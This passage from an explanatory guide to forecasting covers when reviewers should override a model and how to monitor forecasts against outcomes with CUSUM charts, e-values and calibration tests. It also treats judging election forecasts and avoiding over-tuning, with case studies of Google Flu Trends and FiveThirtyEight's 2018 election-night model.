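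An algorithm can also learn how much weight to give human judgement. *Demand Planning for the Digital Supply Chain* tested a method called Human-Guided Learning, which trains a model by repeatedly adjusting the weights on human judgement and on the model's own predictions. In a laboratory experiment and a field study, the method was more accurate than ordinary overrides, statistically correcting people's forecasts, combining separate forecasts, and feeding judgement into the model.

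### Overriding a more accurate system

As forecasting systems improve, more reviewers will be checking forecasts better than any they could make themselves. It is not yet clear how common this is. In *Introduction to the Special Issue on Judgment in Forecasting*, Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues summarise a 2023 study in which Abolghasemi and colleagues compared human experts with large language models at retail forecasting, in both ordinary and promotional periods. The language models did not consistently beat the experts, and giving either group advanced statistical forecasts did not always help. But language models have improved so much since then that the study is a poor guide to current ones.

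Even if the system is better than the manager, the manager's forecast can be useful if its errors have different causes. In the invented hospital example, the system's errors have a standard deviation of 10, and the errors of a manager forecasting alone have a standard deviation of 20. The table shows the result of combining the two forecasts when neither is biased.

| Weight on the invented manager's forecast | Standard deviation, independent errors | Standard deviation, errors with a correlation of 0.5 |
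|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| 20% | 8.9 | 10.6 |
| 50% | 11.2 | 13.2 |
| 100% | 20.0 | 20.0 |

If the errors are independent, moving the forecast a fifth of the way towards the manager's view reduces the standard deviation of its error by 11%, but moving it halfway makes the forecast worse. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, any move towards the manager's view makes it worse. In general, a less accurate reviewer can help only if the correlation is below the system's standard deviation divided by the reviewer's, which is 10/20 here. A manager who looks at the same admissions data as the system will probably share many of its errors, so adjusting the forecast is unlikely to improve it much.

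Average accuracy can hide the fact that the manager may know something important on a few particular days. Suppose the manager hears of a closure by phone on five days a year, and each closure brings 100 extra patients. Correcting those five forecasts removes about 460 patients of absolute error over the year. If the manager also makes small uninformed changes on the other 360 days, with a standard deviation of 4 patients, those changes add about 220. Overall, the manager removes about 240 patients of error, but would remove almost twice as much by leaving the other forecasts alone.

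Reviewers therefore need stronger reasons to override a more accurate system, but overrides are still needed. A general impression that a number looks too high, like some forecasters' first reaction to the forecasts of the 2021 heatwave, becomes a weaker reason as the system improves. A fact the system could not have known remains as good a reason as ever, although such facts become rarer as systems read more sources. *Light-touch forecasting* argues that even with advances in AI, a system can't include all the information available to a planner.

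If the system can accept the missing fact as an input, the reviewer should usually enter it and run the forecast again. In the invented example, the manager would add the closure to the list of notices, and the pipeline would then calculate the extra patients for each site and a new range. A language-model forecaster can receive the fact as text. The reviewer still has to check that the forecast changes by a sensible amount, because the system may not respond to the new information or may respond too strongly. In either case, it is better to override that day's forecast directly.

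A reviewer who disagrees with the system but has no new fact can write down a separate forecast and leave the published one unchanged. After a few months, the records will show whether that person's judgement deserves any weight.

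## Monitoring forecasts against outcomes

Staff need to score both the system's forecasts and people's overrides against outcomes. Suppose the invented hospital pipeline begins to forecast, on average, 10 too few admissions a day, which is one standard deviation of its error. Nobody could detect this from a single day, because even unbiased forecasts miss by 10 or more about one day in three. Over 30 days, however, the average error would be more than five standard errors from zero. It is difficult to detect such a change early without raising too many false alarms.

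### What to track

The table lists five useful statistics, with the values they should have in the invented pipeline and how much they vary by chance.

| Statistic | Calculation | Value when all is well | Standard error over 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias | Mean error | 0 | 1.0 |
| Spread | Standard deviation of the errors | 10 | 0.7 |
| Skill | 1 − (system's mean absolute error ÷ baseline's) | As in the backtest | Depends on the baseline |
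| Interval coverage | Share of outcomes inside the 80% interval | 80% | 4 percentage points |
| Calibration | Share of events given 70% that happen | 70% | 10 percentage points, if 20 of the days have such a forecast |

Skill can fall while the system's own error barely changes. During the pandemic, for example, the skill of King and colleagues' model against the rolling average fell from 38% to 14%. If the system's and the baseline's errors both rise, admissions have probably become harder to forecast.

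When a forecast gives a full probability distribution, staff can record where the outcome falls within it. For example, an outcome at the 90th percentile scores 0.9. If the forecasts are calibrated, these scores spread evenly between 0 and 1. Scores that pile up at one end indicate bias, while a pile-up at both ends indicates that the distributions are too narrow.

Staff should calculate each statistic separately for subgroups and horizons (how far ahead the forecast looks), because errors can cancel. If the invented pipeline forecasts 8 too few at site A and 8 too many at site B, the total shows no bias. Combining seasons can hide errors too. Arnold, Henzi and Ziegel (2021), in *Sequentially valid tests for forecast calibration*, found that day-ahead temperature forecasts for the German island of Helgoland were too low from January to June and fairly well calibrated from July to December.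 The forecasting model had separate settings for April–September and October–March, and neither period matched the months with the bias.

Testing every statistic produces false alarms. Five statistics for each of three sites and their total, at three horizons, make 60 numbers, and a 5% test would flag about three of them by chance. It is better to base alarms on a few statistics and use the rest for diagnosis.

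### Detecting a lasting bias

The simplest monitor is a control chart, which looks at one error at a time. With *e* for the error and *σ* for its usual standard deviation, a three-sigma chart signals when

|*e*| > 3*σ*

In the invented example, the limits are −30 and +30. With a bias of 10, an error has to be only two standard deviations above its new average to exceed the upper limit. This happens on 2.3% of days, so the average wait is 44 days, but one time in ten it is more than 100 days.

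A tracking signal adds up the errors and divides the sum by the mean absolute error (MAE):

Tracking signal = Σ*e* / MAE

A common rule is to investigate when the sum of errors divided by the mean absolute error (MAE) goes beyond −4 or +4. In the invented example, the MAE is about 8, so the limits are sums of ±32 admissions. A daily bias of 10 admissions reaches a limit in about four days. But the sum of unbiased errors also wanders further from zero over time, so staff would get a false alarm about every two weeks, even if they reset the sum after each one. Widening the limits to about ±23 would reduce false alarms to one a year, but a bias of 10 would then take about 19 days from a reset to reach a limit.

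A cumulative sum, or CUSUM, solves this problem by subtracting a small allowance from each error and never letting the total fall below zero. It keeps one total for forecasts that are too low and another for forecasts that are too high. With *z* = *e*/*σ*, they are

*C*⁺ = max(0, previous *C*⁺ + *z* − *k*)

*C*⁻ = max(0, previous *C*⁻ − *z* − *k*)

The chart signals when either total exceeds *h*. The usual values for detecting a bias of one standard deviation are *k* = 0.5 and *h* = 5. In the invented example, the chart therefore subtracts 5 admissions from each day's error and signals when the total exceeds 50. The table shows the upward total after a bias of 10 begins on day 1.

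| Day | Invented error | CUSUM, in admissions | Tracking signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 7 | 1.5 |
| 2 | −4 | 0 | 1.0 |
| 3 | 18 | 13 | 3.3 |
| 4 | 9 | 17 | 4.4 |
| 5 | 21 | 33 | 7.0 |
| 6 | 3 | 31 | 7.4 |
| 7 | 16 | 42 | 9.4 |
| 8 | 7 | 44 | 10.3 |
| 9 | 19 | 58 | 12.6 |

The CUSUM signals on day 9, although no single error comes near 30. The textbook chapter *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* gives average times to a signal, and the next table converts them to the invented hospital's units. The row for zero bias shows the average time to a false alarm.

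| Lasting bias, in admissions | Three-sigma chart | CUSUM | CUSUM with a head start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 370 days | 465 days | 430 days |
| 5 | 155 | 38 | 29 |
| 10 | 44 | 10 | 6 |
| 20 | 6.3 | 4.0 | 2.4 |
| 30 | 2.0 | 2.6 | 1.5 |

The CUSUM detects small biases much faster than the control chart and has fewer false alarms, but the control chart detects very large biases slightly faster, so many organisations run both. Staff can give the CUSUM a head start by setting both its totals to half the limit instead of zero. This is useful just after a repair, when they want to know quickly if the repair has failed.

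A CUSUM chart whose *k* is half the size of a given bias detects that bias at least as fast as any other chart with the same false alarm rate. Bourazas (2026), in *Statistical Process Control*, attributes this result to Moustakides. To set *k*, staff have to decide in advance how large a bias matters.

False alarms also add up across series. Four CUSUMs, one for each of the three invented sites and one for their total, would produce about three a year. A retailer with a CUSUM for each of 10,000 products would get about 21 a day.

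#### When the assumptions fail

These figures assume that the errors are independent and normally distributed with a known standard deviation, and that the bias starts suddenly and stays constant. If staff at the invented hospital estimated the standard deviation as 9 when it was really 10, the three-sigma chart would give a false alarm every 144 days instead of every 370. With the heavy-tailed distribution used earlier for the retailer's sales, false alarms would come about every 76 days.

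Correlation between successive errors can matter even more. Bourazas describes a CUSUM that should produce a false alarm every 200 observations. If each error has a correlation of 0.5 with the one before, the interval falls to 38. If the correlation is −0.5, the interval rises to 743, and the chart becomes slow to detect real changes.

Forecast errors are often correlated. A flu outbreak missing from the model's inputs will make the forecasts too low for several days in a row. Week-ahead forecasts have correlated errors even if the model is perfect, because a surprise on Tuesday affects every forecast that the pipeline issued in the previous week.

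The standard remedy is to fit a time-series model to the errors from a period when the forecasts were performing well, and chart only the part of each error that the model can't predict from earlier ones. This restores the intended false alarm rate but makes a lasting bias harder to detect, because the model predicts part of the bias from earlier errors. With a correlation of 0.5, a CUSUM on the remainder would take about four weeks instead of ten days to detect the hypothetical bias of 10 admissions. For one-day-ahead forecasts, it may be better to use the correlation to improve the forecasts.

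### How many cases a probability forecast needs

Testing calibration takes much longer, because a yes-or-no outcome provides less information than an error measured in admissions. *Information, incentives, and goals in election forecasts* (Gelman, Hullman and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of ten independent events, each forecast at 70%. The standard error of the success rate is 14 percentage points, so anything from five to nine successes is consistent with good calibration.

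Suppose events with a stated probability of 70% really happen 60% of the time. The number of independent cases needed to detect this is approximately

*n* = [(1.96√(*p*₀(1 − *p*₀)) + 0.84√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁))) / (*p*₀ − *p*₁)]²

where *p*₀ is the stated probability and *p*₁ the true one. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5% in a two-sided test, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference. With 0.7 and 0.6, the answer is about 170. If the true figure were 65%, it would be about 680. If the invented pipeline gave a probability near 70% on one day in ten, collecting 170 cases would take almost five years. Staff can pool forecasts with different probabilities to get an answer sooner, but errors at high and low probabilities may then cancel.

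Comparing two forecasters on the same questions is easier, because luck affects both. *Who has the best probabilities?* (2025) shows that if two forecasters' probabilities typically differ by *δ*, the difference between their average Brier scores over *N* independent questions has a standard deviation of at most *δ*/√*N*. With a typical difference of 0.1 and 100 questions, their average scores must differ by more than 0.02 before luck becomes an unlikely explanation. By this standard, the winners of the tournaments the paper examined had probably been lucky.

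Detecting smaller differences takes far more data. *Foresight Arena* (2026), a benchmark for AI forecasting agents, compares them with the consensus on prediction markets. In its simulations, the agents' scores differed from the market's by 0.003 to 0.008. Detecting differences of that size with 80% power would take 2,200 to 15,500 predictions.

### Looking more than once

These sample sizes assume that staff fix the number of cases in advance and test once. People who monitor a pipeline look at the results repeatedly and may stop when they see a problem. Each look is another chance for noise to cross the limit. If staff run a 5% test at ten equally spaced points as the data accumulate, a perfectly calibrated system fails at least once about 19% of the time. With 100 looks, this rises to about 37%.

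Waiting until the end of an evaluation period to test forecasts avoids false alarms but can miss real problems. Arnold and colleagues tested corrected weather forecasts from 2009 to early 2014 for 22 German stations. At Schwerin, the day-ahead forecasts of wind gusts looked well calibrated over the whole period. Yet the evidence of miscalibration had been overwhelming by the end of 2011, before later data cancelled it out.

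With e-values, people can check forecasts against outcomes as often as they like. An e-value measures evidence against a hypothesis, such as "these forecasts are calibrated". It can't be negative, and its expected value is at most 1 if the hypothesis is true.

One way to understand an e-value is as the winnings from a bet. Suppose someone starts with a stake of 1 and bets against a series of 70% forecasts because the true figure might be 60%. Each time the event happens, the stake is multiplied by 0.6/0.7, or 0.857. Each time it doesn't, the multiplier is 0.4/0.3, or 1.333. If 70% is correct, the average multiplier is

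0.7 × 0.857 + 0.3 × 1.333 = 1

so the bettor can't expect to make a profit. A result called Ville's inequality then limits the chance that the stake *ever* reaches 20 to one in 20. Staff can check it after every case and reject the forecasts as soon as it gets there, with no more than a 5% risk of a false alarm.

If the true probability is 60%, the stake takes about 140 cases on average to reach 20, and has about a 75% chance of doing so within 170. That is close to the 80% power of the fixed test, but it overstates how well the method would do in practice, because the bettor happened to choose the right alternative and real systems have to learn how to bet from earlier outcomes. In simulations with 360 forecasts, Arnold and colleagues found that their e-values had similar power to established tests when users could stop early, and less power when users looked only at the end.

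At Schwerin, the e-value exceeded 10 million. Calibrated forecasts would produce a value that high with a probability of less than one in 10 million. The study covered 198 combinations of station, weather variable and horizon, and after correcting for all of them the probability is still below one in 50,000.

For forecasts more than one step ahead, the outcomes overlap, so staff can't simply multiply the results. *Assessing the calibration of multivariate probabilistic forecasts* (2023) gives a stricter limit for this case. For forecasts three days ahead, the e-value must reach about 60 instead of 20.

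A long good record also makes this kind of test slow. After 200 well-calibrated cases, the stake in the example would typically have fallen to about 0.01. If the forecasts then went wrong, the stake would take about 190 more cases just to get back to 1. A CUSUM avoids this by starting again from zero whenever the evidence disappears. Bourazas shows that the general form of the CUSUM adds up the logarithms of the same kind of multiplier. Because it restarts, a CUSUM will eventually raise a false alarm, whereas an e-value probably never will. An e-value is therefore better for deciding whether a new model is calibrated, and a CUSUM for noticing when an established one goes wrong.

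### Rare, late and self-altering outcomes

Checking the forecast probability of a rare event takes many cases. Detecting that an event forecast at 1% actually happens 2% of the time takes about 1,000. If an event has not happened in *n* independent cases, staff can rule out only probabilities above about 3/*n*, so 100 days without the event are consistent with a daily probability of up to about 3%. Monitoring a related quantity that varies every day is usually more informative. The invented trust may see more than 230 admissions only once in two years, but it can check the spread of its forecast errors every month.

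Late outcomes delay every alarm. If a fault in the invented pipeline affected only forecasts 21 days ahead, staff couldn't check the first faulty forecast for three weeks, and a CUSUM would need at least another ten days or so to raise an alarm. If the fault also affected the one-day-ahead forecasts, staff would find it sooner there. Outcomes can also be incomplete at first, like the half-day of records from the invented site C. Staff should score forecasts only after the counts have had time to settle, and keep each version of the counts so that a later revision isn't mistaken for a change in the forecasts.

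Some questions can resolve early only if the answer is "yes". Suppose a system gives each of 100 events a 30% chance of happening by the end of the year. If the system is calibrated, about 15 of the events may have happened by June, but no question can have resolved "no" yet. Anyone who scores only the resolved questions will conclude that events given a 30% chance always happen. Scoring fairly requires waiting until all the questions with the same deadline have resolved.

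Forecasts can also change the outcome. Suppose the invented pipeline forecasts 240 admissions, the trust diverts ambulances to another hospital, and only 205 patients come. The record shows an error of −35, although the forecast was useful and may have been exactly right. Leaving out such days would limit the record to days when nobody thought the forecast needed action. It is better to record what staff did and, where possible, to score a quantity that their action doesn't affect, such as admissions plus diverted patients.

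An election forecast can keep some people from voting, and nobody can add their votes back when checking the forecast against the result. In experiments reported in *Projecting Confidence* (Westwood, Messing and Lelkes, 2021), forecasts of each candidate's chance of winning made people more certain of the result and reduced turnout. *Forecasting* (2020), a review of the field, notes that parties, campaigns and investors also follow these forecasts. The effect of lower turnout on the result depends on which side's supporters stay at home, so it is hard to estimate from one election.

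### How long it takes to judge a presidential forecast

US presidential elections are rare, and the forecasts may affect them. Grimmer, Knox and Westwood (2024), in *Assessing the Reliability of Probabilistic US Presidential Election Forecasts May Take Decades*, calculated how many elections it would take to judge the forecasters. They compared a forecaster with a fixed chance of naming the winner to a pundit who flips a coin, and asked after how many elections the forecaster would have a 95% chance of being ahead.

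| Forecaster's accuracy | Elections | Years |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 6 | 24 |
| 85% | 12 | 48 |
| 75% | 24 | 96 |
| 55% | 559 | 2,236 |

The 75% comes from FiveThirtyEight's record of naming the winner in three of the previous four elections. The sample-size formula above gives a similar answer, about 29 elections. Telling two good forecasters apart takes much longer. If the true chance of a win were always 89%, a forecaster who said 89% would need 2,588 years to have a 95% chance of a better Brier score than one who said 85%.

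Results from individual states help less than their number suggests. If a forecaster's successes have variance *σ*² and a correlation *ρ* between any two states in the same election, the variance of the measured accuracy over *T* elections and *N* states is

*σ*²(1 − *ρ*)/(*NT*) + *σ*²*ρ*/*T*

Adding states provides limited extra information because their results are correlated. With 50 states and a correlation of 0.2, one election provides less information than five independent results. Grimmer and colleagues also simulated elections from FiveThirtyEight's 2020 model and compared a perfect forecaster with four real forecasts. It took 14 to 22 elections, or 56 to 88 years, for state-level Brier scores to distinguish the perfect forecaster from the others. Gelman had found suspiciously low correlations between states in these simulations. If he was right, actual state results provide less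 independent information than the simulated ones, and the true times may be longer.

In his reply, *Why are we making probabilistic election forecasts?* (2024), Gelman agreed that nobody will have enough data to choose between reasonable forecasts. He disagreed about the coin flip, because forecasters predict the margin as well as the winner. A forecast that correctly predicts a landslide, as in 1984, shows more skill than a lucky guess in a close race, but counting correct winners gives both the same credit. Elliott Morris, then at FiveThirtyEight, also favoured scoring vote shares and suggested a harder baseline than a coin flip, such as each state's previous result.

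A simple calculation supports Gelman's point about the coin flip. Suppose a candidate's vote share varies around 50% with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, and a forecaster's errors have a standard deviation of 2 points. The forecaster names the winner about 87% of the time, so it would take roughly 11 or 12 elections to distinguish the forecaster from a coin flip by counting winners. After only four elections, the forecaster has a 95% chance of having a lower squared error than someone who always predicts a tie.

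If two election forecasters' errors have standard deviations of 2.0 and 2.2, it takes about 300 elections to show that the first forecaster is more accurate when their errors are independent. It still takes nearly 60 when the errors have a correlation of 0.9.

Grimmer and colleagues replied that a pundit who took account of elections with obvious winners would be harder to beat than a coin flip. That is true, but it changes the question from whether forecasts contain information to whether they add anything to what informed people already know.

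An overconfident forecast can fail much sooner. In 2016, the Princeton Election Consortium gave Donald Trump a 1% chance of winning and FiveThirtyEight gave him 18%, according to Novak's *Be Wrong the Right Number of Times*. If the two models seemed equally credible beforehand, Trump's victory made FiveThirtyEight's 18 times as likely to be the better one. Counting only the states each model got wrong, as if states were independent, gives odds of about three to one. If Hillary Clinton had won, the odds would have favoured Princeton by only 1.2 to one, so one election can discredit an extreme forecast but can't do much to confirm it.

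#### What can be monitored between elections

Less prominent contests provide more outcomes to check forecasts against, though races held on the same day share polling errors. Sethi, Seager and colleagues (2025), in *Political prediction and the wisdom of crowds*, measured models by the profit of an imaginary trader who believed their forecasts and bet on prediction markets. No model beat the market on the main contract, but some clearly did in less visible races. This test uses every change in the forecasts and prices as well as the result, but it measures skill only relative to the market.

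Reviewers can also learn from how an election forecast moves before anyone votes. A forecast should already include any change that the forecaster can foresee, so its next move should be unpredictable. This is called the martingale property, and it also limits how much the forecast should move in total. If a forecast starts at probability *p*, the squares of all its later changes, including the final jump to 0 or 1, should add up to *p*(1 − *p*) on average.

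If a forecast starts at 60% and doesn't overreact or underreact to news, the squares of its changes should add up to 0.24 on average, including the final move to 0% or 100%. Each swing of 20 percentage points adds 0.04, so six such swings reach that total before the election. Real news can push a single campaign above the average, but a forecaster who exceeds it in many races is overreacting. Gelman and colleagues acknowledge that neither *The Economist*'s 2020 forecast nor FiveThirtyEight's should be expected to have the martingale property, meaning that the expected change in the forecast is always zero, and they consider this a flaw in both.

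### Reading an alarm

When the CUSUM for the invented hospital signals on day 9, as in the example above, staff first estimate when the change began. Bourazas recommends using the first day after the total was last at zero (here, day 3). The real change was on day 1, so staff should also look at the days around the estimate. The errors since day 3 average 13, more than the true bias of 10, because an alarm is more likely after a run of unusually large errors.

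Staff should also check whether the errors have grown in both directions. A CUSUM designed to detect bias reacts to this too. In one of Bourazas's examples, doubling the standard deviation while the bias stays at zero shortens the average time to a signal from 200 observations to about 15.

There are then four main explanations.

| Explanation | Evidence to look for in the invented example |
|---|---|
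| The world changed | Separate records, such as ambulance arrivals, change at the same time, and the baseline's errors usually do too |
| A data source changed | Recorded admissions change but separate records don't, often at one site and on the date of a new system or definition |
| A fault in the pipeline | The last good version gives a different forecast from the same saved inputs, or the saved inputs differ from the source |
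| Chance | None of these checks finds anything, and later errors average about zero |

The way errors change over time can help identify their cause. After a sudden, lasting rise in admissions, the invented model's errors would shrink to zero over a week as its seven-day average caught up, as in the example of the long closure. A bias that stays at 10 must have another cause. Post-processing might be dropping 10 patients a day, or admissions might be growing steadily by 2.5 a day, which would produce an error of 10 because the average lags four days behind. Staff could easily distinguish these two causes, because growth at that rate would raise daily admissions by 75 in a month.

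A change in definition can be harder to recognise. If site A started counting patients who stay only a few hours as admissions, the inputs and the outcomes would both rise, and the forecasts would soon look accurate again. The model would be working correctly, but bed managers would be preparing for patients who don't need a bed overnight.

Staff need new data to test whether the alarm was due to chance, because the errors that set it off were bound to look unusual. The average of the next 20 errors will be above 5 about 99% of the time if the bias of 10 in this invented example is real, but only about 1% of the time if there is no bias. Staff should do the other checks first, because they take hours and collecting new data takes weeks.

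The share of alarms that are false also depends on how often real changes occur. If the invented pipeline has two lasting changes a year and the CUSUM detects both, about 28% of its alarms will be false, because it also raises a false alarm about every 15 months.

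## Changing the model without over-tuning it

Staff feel pressure to change the model after an alarm, or just a run of days with poor forecasts. Over-tuning means changing the model so often, or in response to so few errors, that it fits noise. This can happen when staff correct the model after every error, or when they try many changes and keep whichever did best on past data.

### Correcting for the last error

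The statistician W. Edwards Deming, known for his work on quality control, used a funnel to show that correcting every error can make results more variable. Someone aims the funnel at a target and drops marbles through it, and each marble comes to rest a little way off. If the person moves the funnel after each drop by the full size of the miss, in the opposite direction, the marbles end up more widely scattered than if the funnel had stayed still. Deming called such changes "tampering", which the Deming Institute describes as changing a process without first studying why its results vary.

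Suppose the invented hospital pipeline is unbiased, and its errors are independent with a standard deviation of 10. On Monday, it forecasts 200 patients and 212 come, so staff add 12 to all later forecasts. Nothing had changed at the hospitals, so the adjustment makes Tuesday's forecast 12 too high on average.

Let *e*₁ and *e*₂ be the errors that the untouched model would have made on two successive days. After the first day, staff set the correction to the value that would have made that day's forecast exactly right, which is *e*₁. The error on the second day is then

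*e*₂ − *e*₁

The variances of independent errors add even when one error is subtracted from the other, so the new variance is 10² + 10² = 200. The standard deviation of the hypothetical pipeline's error rises from 10 to about 14.

Singer and Ben-Gal (2007), in *The Funnel Experiment*, cite the same doubling for the marbles. In a worked example of 15 drops in Reshef's *Tampering with a System vs. System Improvement*, the mean squared miss is 7.6 when the funnel stays still and 20.7 when it moves after every drop. The second figure is 2.7 times the first, which shows how much a short run can differ from the average.

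Correcting every error also makes the pipeline harder to monitor. Successive errors then have a correlation of −0.5, because each day's random variation affects that day's error and, with the opposite sign, the next day's. Bourazas's figures show that the CUSUM is slow to detect real changes when errors are correlated in this way.

#### When correction helps

Deming's result depends on the errors being independent. If successive errors have a correlation of *ρ* and the untouched model's errors have a standard deviation of *σ*, full correction gives a variance of

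2*σ*²(1 − *ρ*)

This is below *σ*² only if *ρ* is more than 0.5. With a correlation of 0.8, full correction would reduce the invented pipeline's standard deviation from 10 to 6.3. *EWMA and industrial applications to feedback adjustment and control* (Henderson, 2001) confirms Deming's claim for stable processes in theory and by simulation, but points out that many industrial processes drift. *Can We Adjust Our Way to Quality?* (Wheeler, 2023) also accepts that adjustments reduce variation when they respond to real changes.

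If staff don't know whether errors will persist, one option is to correct for only part of each error. Portland State University's *Exponential Smoothing Forecasting* describes a common method that moves the next forecast by a fixed share, *α*, of the last error. For a stable process, a formula in SAS's *EWMACHART Statement* implies that the method multiplies the error variance by 2/(2 − *α*).

The table shows the standard deviation of the error for an invented forecast that starts at 200 and changes only through these corrections. In the drifting case, the underlying level of admissions moves up or down every day by a random amount with a standard deviation of 5.

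| Share of each error corrected | Stable admissions | Drifting admissions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.0 | 29 after 30 days, and rising |
| 10% | 10.3 | 15.4 |
| 20% | 10.5 | 13.4 |
| 40% | 11.2 | 12.8 |
| 100% | 14.1 | 15.0 |

Correcting 20% of each error adds very little error if admissions are stable, and prevents most of the error that drift would otherwise cause. The invented pipeline already does something similar by averaging the past seven days. A seven-day average behaves much like correcting 25% of each error, according to SAS's rule for comparing the two methods. Staff who add their own daily correction are therefore correcting the same errors twice.

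Another option is to wait for an alarm before adjusting anything, an idea that Singer and Ben-Gal attribute to Box and Kramer. This suits processes that are usually stable but occasionally jump, whereas partial adjustment suits those that drift continually.

### The best of many variants

Staff can also fit the model to noise without reacting to any single error. Suppose the invented trust tests 100 changes to its model on the same 100 past days. None of the changes has a real effect on accuracy, and their results are independent. The measured improvement in mean absolute error for each change has a standard error of 0.3 admissions.

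If a team tests 100 useless changes, the average measured improvement will be close to zero, but the best change will look about 2.5 standard errors better than the average. In the invented pipeline, that is 0.75 admissions, or 9% of the mean absolute error of 8. The best of ten useless changes would look about 1.5 standard errors better, and the best of 1,000 about 3.2. Testing each change separately at the 5% level doesn't prevent this, because there is a 99% chance that at least one of the 100 will pass.

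Real variants usually resemble one another, which reduces the problem. If the results of the 100 changes had a pairwise correlation of 0.75, the best would look only about 1.25 standard errors better than average.

Some changes may help, but the measured improvement of the best-scoring change will still tend to overstate its benefit. Suppose the true effects of the 100 hypothetical changes vary around zero with a standard deviation of 0.1 admissions, while the measurement error stays at 0.3. The best-scoring change would appear to improve the forecast by about 0.8 admissions a day, but its true improvement would be about 0.08.

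#### Backtest overfitting

In finance, researchers can test thousands of trading rules on the same price history. Bailey, Borwein, López de Prado and colleagues (2014), in *Pseudo-Mathematics and Financial Charlatanism*, calculated how easily this produces a worthless rule with an impressive backtest. They measured performance by the Sharpe ratio, a strategy's average return above that of a safe investment divided by the standard deviation of those excess returns.

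For a worthless rule, the annual Sharpe ratio measured over *y* years has a standard error of about 1/√*y*. If the best of *N* independent rules is expected to look *m* standard errors better than average, its Sharpe ratio will be about *m*/√*y*. It therefore reaches 1, which many investors would consider good, when

*y* = *m*²

For 45 rules, *m* is about 2.24, so *y* is 5. Someone with five years of data who tries more than 45 independent rules should expect to find one with a Sharpe ratio above 1 even if all of them are worthless. With two years of data, seven rules are enough. A reader can't judge the published backtest without knowing how many rules the researcher tried.

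In *The Probability of Backtest Overfitting* (2017), the same group proposed a way to test the selection process itself:

1. Record how every variant performed in each period, and divide the history into an even number of blocks, such as 16.
2. Choose half the blocks and find the variant that did best in them.
3. See how that variant ranks in the other half.
4. Repeat this for every way of choosing half the blocks. There are 12,870 ways with 16 blocks.

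The probability of overfitting is the share of these splits in which the winner falls below the median in the other half. If the variants are equally useless, this happens about half the time. A low share means that the winner's advantage usually lasts across the blocks, but it doesn't rule out leakage, which can help the same variant in both halves. The method also requires a record of the variants that failed, and teams often don't keep one.

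#### An untouched test period

The usual defence is to reserve part of the data, design the change without looking at that part, and test only the final version on it, once. If the invented trust reserved another 100 days and tested only the winner of its 100 useless changes on them, the expected improvement would be zero, and the apparent gain of 0.75 would probably disappear.

The reserved period becomes a less reliable test each time it is reused. If the winner fails and staff keep going back for other candidates, they are selecting on the reserved days as well. After 20 useless candidates, the best will look about 1.9 standard errors better, even though nobody used the reserved data for fitting. This is true whether one person tested all 20 or several people shared the testing.

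*The reusable holdout* (Dwork, Feldman, Hardt and colleagues, 2015) describes a way to keep reserved data useful for longer. Researchers can access the reserved data only through software. When a candidate's scores on the training data and the reserved data nearly agree, the software returns only the training score, which the researchers already have. When the scores differ, it returns the reserved score with random noise added. Researchers learn less about the reserved data from each test, so they can run many more tests before the results become misleading.

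Bailey and colleagues are sceptical of reserved data, partly because researchers often know what happened in the reserved period even if they haven't looked at the data. Anyone designing a hospital model today, for example, knows there was a pandemic in 2020. Live forecasts avoid this problem because each day adds a test case that nobody has seen.

### Google Flu Trends

From 2008 to 2015, Google Flu Trends used Google searches to estimate how many Americans were visiting doctors with flu-like symptoms. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) collected the same information from doctors but published it one to two weeks later.

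Ginsberg, Mohebbi and colleagues (2009) describe the original model in *Detecting influenza epidemics using search engine query data*. They took 50 million common search terms and tested how closely each followed the CDC's figures for nine regions over 128 weeks, a total of 1,152 data points. They ranked the terms and combined the best 45 into a single predictor. Terms just below the cut-off included "high school basketball", which Americans play and search for during the flu season.

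Chance alone can produce a close match when 50 million search terms are compared with the CDC's flu figures. Weekly flu figures rise and fall smoothly and follow the seasons, so 1,152 of them contain much less information than 1,152 independent observations. If they held only as much information as 30 independent observations, the best of 50 million useless terms would have a correlation of about 0.8 with the CDC's figures.

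Google tested the model on 42 later weeks of data that it had held back, and the model's estimates had an average correlation of 0.97 with the CDC's figures. But those weeks covered only one ordinary flu season. A model that had partly learned to detect winter would also have done well, so the test could not show whether this one had.

The 2009 H1N1 pandemic did separate them, because its first wave came in the spring and summer. The model greatly underestimated that wave. In September 2009, Google introduced a new version with about 160 terms, fitted to data that included the first months of the pandemic. This version tracked the autumn wave well.

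Google Flu Trends later began to overestimate instead. *The Parable of Google Flu* (Lazer et al., 2014) reports that its estimates were too high in 100 of the 108 weeks from August 2011. In the winter of 2012–13, it estimated more than twice as many visits as the CDC. A simple projection from the CDC's reports for earlier weeks had an average error of 0.31 percentage points, compared with 0.49 for Google's model. Combining the two reduced the error to 0.23, so the searches still contained useful information.

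The cause of the overestimates is disputed. Google blamed heavy news coverage of flu, which led healthy people to search for it. Lazer and colleagues thought this might explain one winter but not more than two years of overestimates, especially since the model had coped with earlier flu scares. They considered changes to the search engine more likely. Google had begun to suggest related searches and to offer possible diagnoses to people who typed in symptoms, and both could have increased searches for flu even if no more people were ill. They also criticised the original choice of search terms. Outsiders couldn't settle the question because Google had never published the full list of terms.

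Choosing 45 terms from 50 million made overfitting likely, but neglect also contributed to the later failure. Google left the 2009 version largely unchanged until October 2013. Lazer and colleagues found that one week's error helped to predict the next, so correction could have reduced the errors. A weekly comparison with the baseline would have shown the problem long before the winter of 2012–13.

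### FiveThirtyEight's election night in 2018

Google had years to change its model, whereas FiveThirtyEight had minutes. On the night of the US midterm elections in November 2018, FiveThirtyEight published a live forecast of which party would control the House of Representatives, updating it as states counted votes.

Salon's *The needle and the damage done* gives the Democrats' initial chance of winning in the forecast as 86%, and Howe (2018), in *Nate Silver Calls Timeout on Election Forecast as 538 Model Moves Drastically*, gives it as 87.5%. At 7:48 p.m., Nate Silver wrote that the night was going well for them by the model's estimate, and that it was hard to know whether a live model was too cautious or too aggressive. About half an hour later, the model put their chance at only 39.3%.

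Partial counts are difficult to interpret because the places that report first don't represent the country. The Western Journal's *Newest Poll Model Triples Chances of GOP Keeping House* (2018) quotes Nathaniel Rakich of FiveThirtyEight, who explained that many districts already likely to vote Republican, particularly in Florida, had become certain Republican wins in the model. Few equally safe Democratic districts had yet had the chance to do the same. A model that doesn't account for reporting order will treat expected Republican wins as evidence about the rest of the country.

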